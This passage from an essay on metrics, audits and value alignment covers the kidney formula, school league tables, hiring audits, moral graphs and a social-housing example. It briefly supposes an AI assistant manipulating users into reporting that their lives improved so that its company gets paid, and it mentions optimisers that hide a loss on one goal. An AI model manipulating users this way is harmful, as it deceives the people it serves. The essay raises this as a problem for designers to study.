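People can use several measures, check what each one does and drop those that do harm. The kidney transplant system is also an example. American patients can start to build up waiting time once a test puts their kidney function at 20 or below. For years, many hospitals used a formula that raised the result by about 16% if the patient was Black. A Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 18 therefore scored about 21 and could not yet start. After patients, doctors and medical students campaigned against this, the transplant network banned such formulas in 2022 and then told hospitals to restore the lost waiting time. By early 2024, more than 14,000 Black patients had received credit for an average of about two years.

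The network therefore removed the measure and compensated people it had harmed. It could compensate them because hospitals had kept the old test results. If hospitals had stored only a final score, nobody could have worked out how much time each patient had lost.

Even with ten variables, an optimiser can sacrifice one of them, because gains on the other nine can hide the loss. Reporting some measures separately makes that loss easier to see.

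Retiring a measure can also do harm. Wales stopped publishing league tables of its secondary schools in 2001, while England continued. Simon Burgess, Deborah Wilson and Jack Worth compared the two countries and found that Welsh results fell relative to English ones by nearly two exam grades per pupil. This is strong evidence that the tables had raised exam results. The researchers measured the effect in exam grades, so they could not tell whether Welsh pupils gained anything that exams miss, such as curiosity. A country that plans to retire a measure should therefore start measuring those other outcomes several years earlier.

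Legally required audits have had a disappointing start. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent bias audit and publish the results. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio is 0.8. Lucas Wright and colleagues had investigators search 391 employers' websites for these audits, and they found 18. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement and lets employers decide whether theirs do.

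### Teaching machines why people want things

Each of these designs adjusts an objective from outside. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which has Koralus among its many co-authors, instead proposes changing how AI systems and institutions represent what people value. The paper describes how a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes engagement in a recommender system, daily active users in the company's reports and quarterly revenue in the market. An AI system that served the company perfectly would still not serve that person. The paper therefore proposes aligning the whole "stack", from the individual user to the market and the state.

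They think that two common ways of representing values leave out too much information. Preferences record what someone chose but not why, so a woman who puts her career before her family looks the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure. Written principles such as "be helpful" can include reasons but can be interpreted in too many ways. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a helpful assistant might supply them, refuse or explain the method.

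Edelman and colleagues instead propose "thick models of value", which have enough structure to distinguish a lasting value from a craving or a slogan, record the reasons for it, and apply it to new cases. The most developed example is a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues that begins with an AI model interviewing people. In one interview, participants consider how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A participant may begin with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". When the interviewer asks what they would pay attention to in making such a choice, the participant may say that the girl should be able to talk to mentors with more life experience.

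Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. Their judgements form a network called a "moral graph", which an algorithm uses to identify the values that people considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and result were fair, even if their own value did not win. The graph can also leave two values unconnected, which represents the nurse's hard choice better than a pair of scores does.

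That result measures whether people liked the procedure, not whether an assistant trained on the graph would give better advice. The researchers who designed the method also ran the test. The filtering is also less neutral than it looks. A devout participant might say that obedience to scripture *is* her value and that the interviewer has translated it into something milder. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical" and say that few exist.

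One of Edelman and colleagues' proposals for the economy shows how hard it is to avoid proxies. An intermediary would negotiate for thousands of users and pay an AI company according to how much their lives improved by their own standards. This would be a better incentive than paying for time spent on an app, but the intermediary would have to measure the improvement. If it relied on users' reports, the company would profit from an assistant that got users to report improvement, whether or not their lives were better. Claude's users, after all, gave above-average ratings to some of the conversations most likely to disempower them. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to manipulation among their unsolved problems.

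### When the safeguard becomes a target

Assemblies, appeals and audits take place in institutions that themselves run on metrics. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting, warned that auditors often cannot judge the quality of a teacher's lessons or a doctor's care, so they check whether the school or hospital has a system for checking quality. The organisation then produces the records they need. In some places, a few staff deal with the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. In others, staff begin to think about their own work in the auditors' categories, which is a collective form of value capture.

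This objection applies to New York's hiring audits. A tool that picked applicants at random would select men and women at about the same rate and get an almost perfect ratio, even though it would be useless for finding good workers. The objection also applies to appeals. If an office has to answer 95% of them within 20 days, its staff can meet the target by sending everyone the same letter.

Power's argument does not show that all checking is empty. The campaign against the kidney formula succeeded because people asked how the formula affected patients, not only whether hospitals had applied it correctly. Some of them had been harmed by it and had no reason to be satisfied with good paperwork.

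The objection has recently returned in a dispute about philosophers who work for AI companies. In an essay published in The Philosopher's *Your Sunday Read* (2026), H. Mustafa Akyol distinguishes thinkers, who ask whether a framework is justified, from "hinkers", who help to implement it more efficiently. Akyol accepts that laws and safety standards matter, but argues that institutions reward compliance more easily than questioning, and that audits, checklists and risk registers gradually replace ethics. An ethics team may then become very good at meeting its requirements without asking who chose them or why.

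The philosopher Luciano Floridi has proposed that philosophers who work for an AI company keep a university post, with the right to publish and dissent. Akyol replies that this protects the philosopher but not necessarily the philosophy, because the daily work can change what she regards as thinking. He presents this as a risk and does not claim that it has happened to anyone. He gives reasons to expect this pressure but does not measure it. One could look for it by comparing how often a company's ethics staff have stopped a project or changed its goal with how often they have only added conditions.

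Rainer Mühlhoff goes further in *Conclusion*, the closing manifesto of his book *The Ethics of AI*. He thinks the companies' values most need aligning, and that democratic regulation is the way to do it. In his view, researchers who find and fix biases are doing free work for the industry unless they also challenge the business behind the product. This criticism is too harsh on the people who corrected the kidney formula, since patients benefited at once. But it does apply to OpenAI's survey, which let the public comment on how the model should behave but not on whether OpenAI should decide.

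### How much time is there?

Today's designs might also not survive gradual disempowerment. A minister may stop convening an assembly once she no longer needs its members' work and taxes. Edelman and colleagues share this worry and suggest taxing economic activity that is detached from human interests. But a government would have to impose the tax, and by then it might have little reason to do so. The designs therefore need to be in place, and hard to abolish, before people lose their bargaining power.

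Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think institutions have more time to adapt to AI than many people fear. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which requires people and organisations to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and much human work to shift towards directing and overseeing AI. If so, institutions already control the pace of adoption and can improve their rules as they go.

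In a September 2025 guide to the essay, they clarified that "normal" does not mean unimportant, since electricity and the internet were normal technologies too. Later that year they wrote an article with forecasters who expect much faster change. Both sides agreed that AI would not remain a normal technology if companies soon built and deployed systems that could do nearly everything people can.

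AI models have improved very quickly since then, but this alone does not refute a theory about adoption. The Swiss survey fits the theory quite well. In late 2025, 87% of respondents had used an AI tool, but only 12% had used specialised tools at work, such as coding assistants. About one person in ten answered the survey, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Relying on slow institutions has two problems. First, people and companies can adopt AI without waiting for them. The nurse does not need her hospital's permission to ask an assistant about her career, and Anthropic decided for itself how long to wait before using a new model to build the next one. Second, institutions are also slow to produce safeguards. Hospitals and courts may adopt AI slowly, but their protections could arrive even later. According to FPF, late technical standards were one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk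 AI. The EU took only about nine months to turn the proposed postponement into law.

### Three households and one flat

All four designs can be used together in allocating social housing. Suppose a city has 300 flats to let each year and 3,000 households on its waiting list. Its software minimises the number of days that flats stand empty, so it gives priority to people who can move in quickly. Three households are competing for one flat. Amina lives with two children in one room of a hostel, and Mr Bell has waited nine years in a damp flat, but the software selects Carlos, who has a tolerable flat, because he can move tomorrow.

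The city first asks an assembly of residents, including people on the list, what the objective should be. They agree that need should matter most and waiting time should also count. The housing office turns this into a weighted score out of ten.

| Household | Need | Waiting time | Score if need counts 60% | Score if need counts 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 9 | 1 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Mr Bell | 5 | 9 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
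| Carlos | 3 | 4 | 3.4 | 3.3 |

Carlos now comes last, as the assembly wanted, but the assembly has not chosen between Amina and Mr Bell. Mr Bell gets the flat if need counts for less than two-thirds, and Amina gets it if need counts for more. Either result is consistent with the statement that need should matter most, so an official could decide the case while appearing only to carry out the public's wishes. The assembly should therefore see examples like these before it finishes. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of combining opinions and found a similar difficulty. No method was best both at producing statements that represented everyone and at producing statements a policymaker could act on.

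Suppose the city sets the weight at 70%, but a clerk has recorded the hostel as a settled home, which lowers Amina's need to 5 and her score to 3.8. Her right to an explanation lets her see the mistake and have it corrected. The AI Act's high-risk list covers decisions about essential public assistance, and the Act's preamble mentions housing. But the correction takes the flat from Mr Bell, who also deserves reasons and a chance to reply. And a household that never learns of a mistake in its record, or is too exhausted to appeal, will stay where it is.

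The city also has to check whether its measure of need works. Many American cities ranked homeless people for housing using the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire its designers meant for quick triage. Researchers found that it tended to give white people higher priority than people of colour, and around the start of 2021 its developer announced that it would phase the questionnaire out. A city could plan for such failures by giving each measure an expiry date and visiting a random sample of the households it had ranked low. It could also survey tenants a year after they moved in, without ever using the answers to judge its staff.

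Finally, an AI interviewer might learn that Amina wants to stay near her mother, who looks after the children while she works. This information, which no need score contains, would help the city decide which flat to offer her, and she would have every reason to answer honestly. If the same interview decided whether she got a flat at all, applicants would soon learn what to say, and those coached by a well-informed friend would do best. The city should therefore use thick descriptions to match people with homes, but not to rank applicants.

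Some harms would remain. A family might arrange its life around the score, turning down a decent private room because it would lose points by moving there. Housing officers who only enter data may lose the ability to notice that a frightened applicant is hiding something. Regular home visits would help with that, as long as nobody sets a target for the number of visits.

The largest remaining harm is that 2,700 households will get nothing this year, however fairly the city ranks them. An assembly that may only adjust the weights cannot change this. It would also need the right to ask why the city has so few homes to let, and the council would have to answer.
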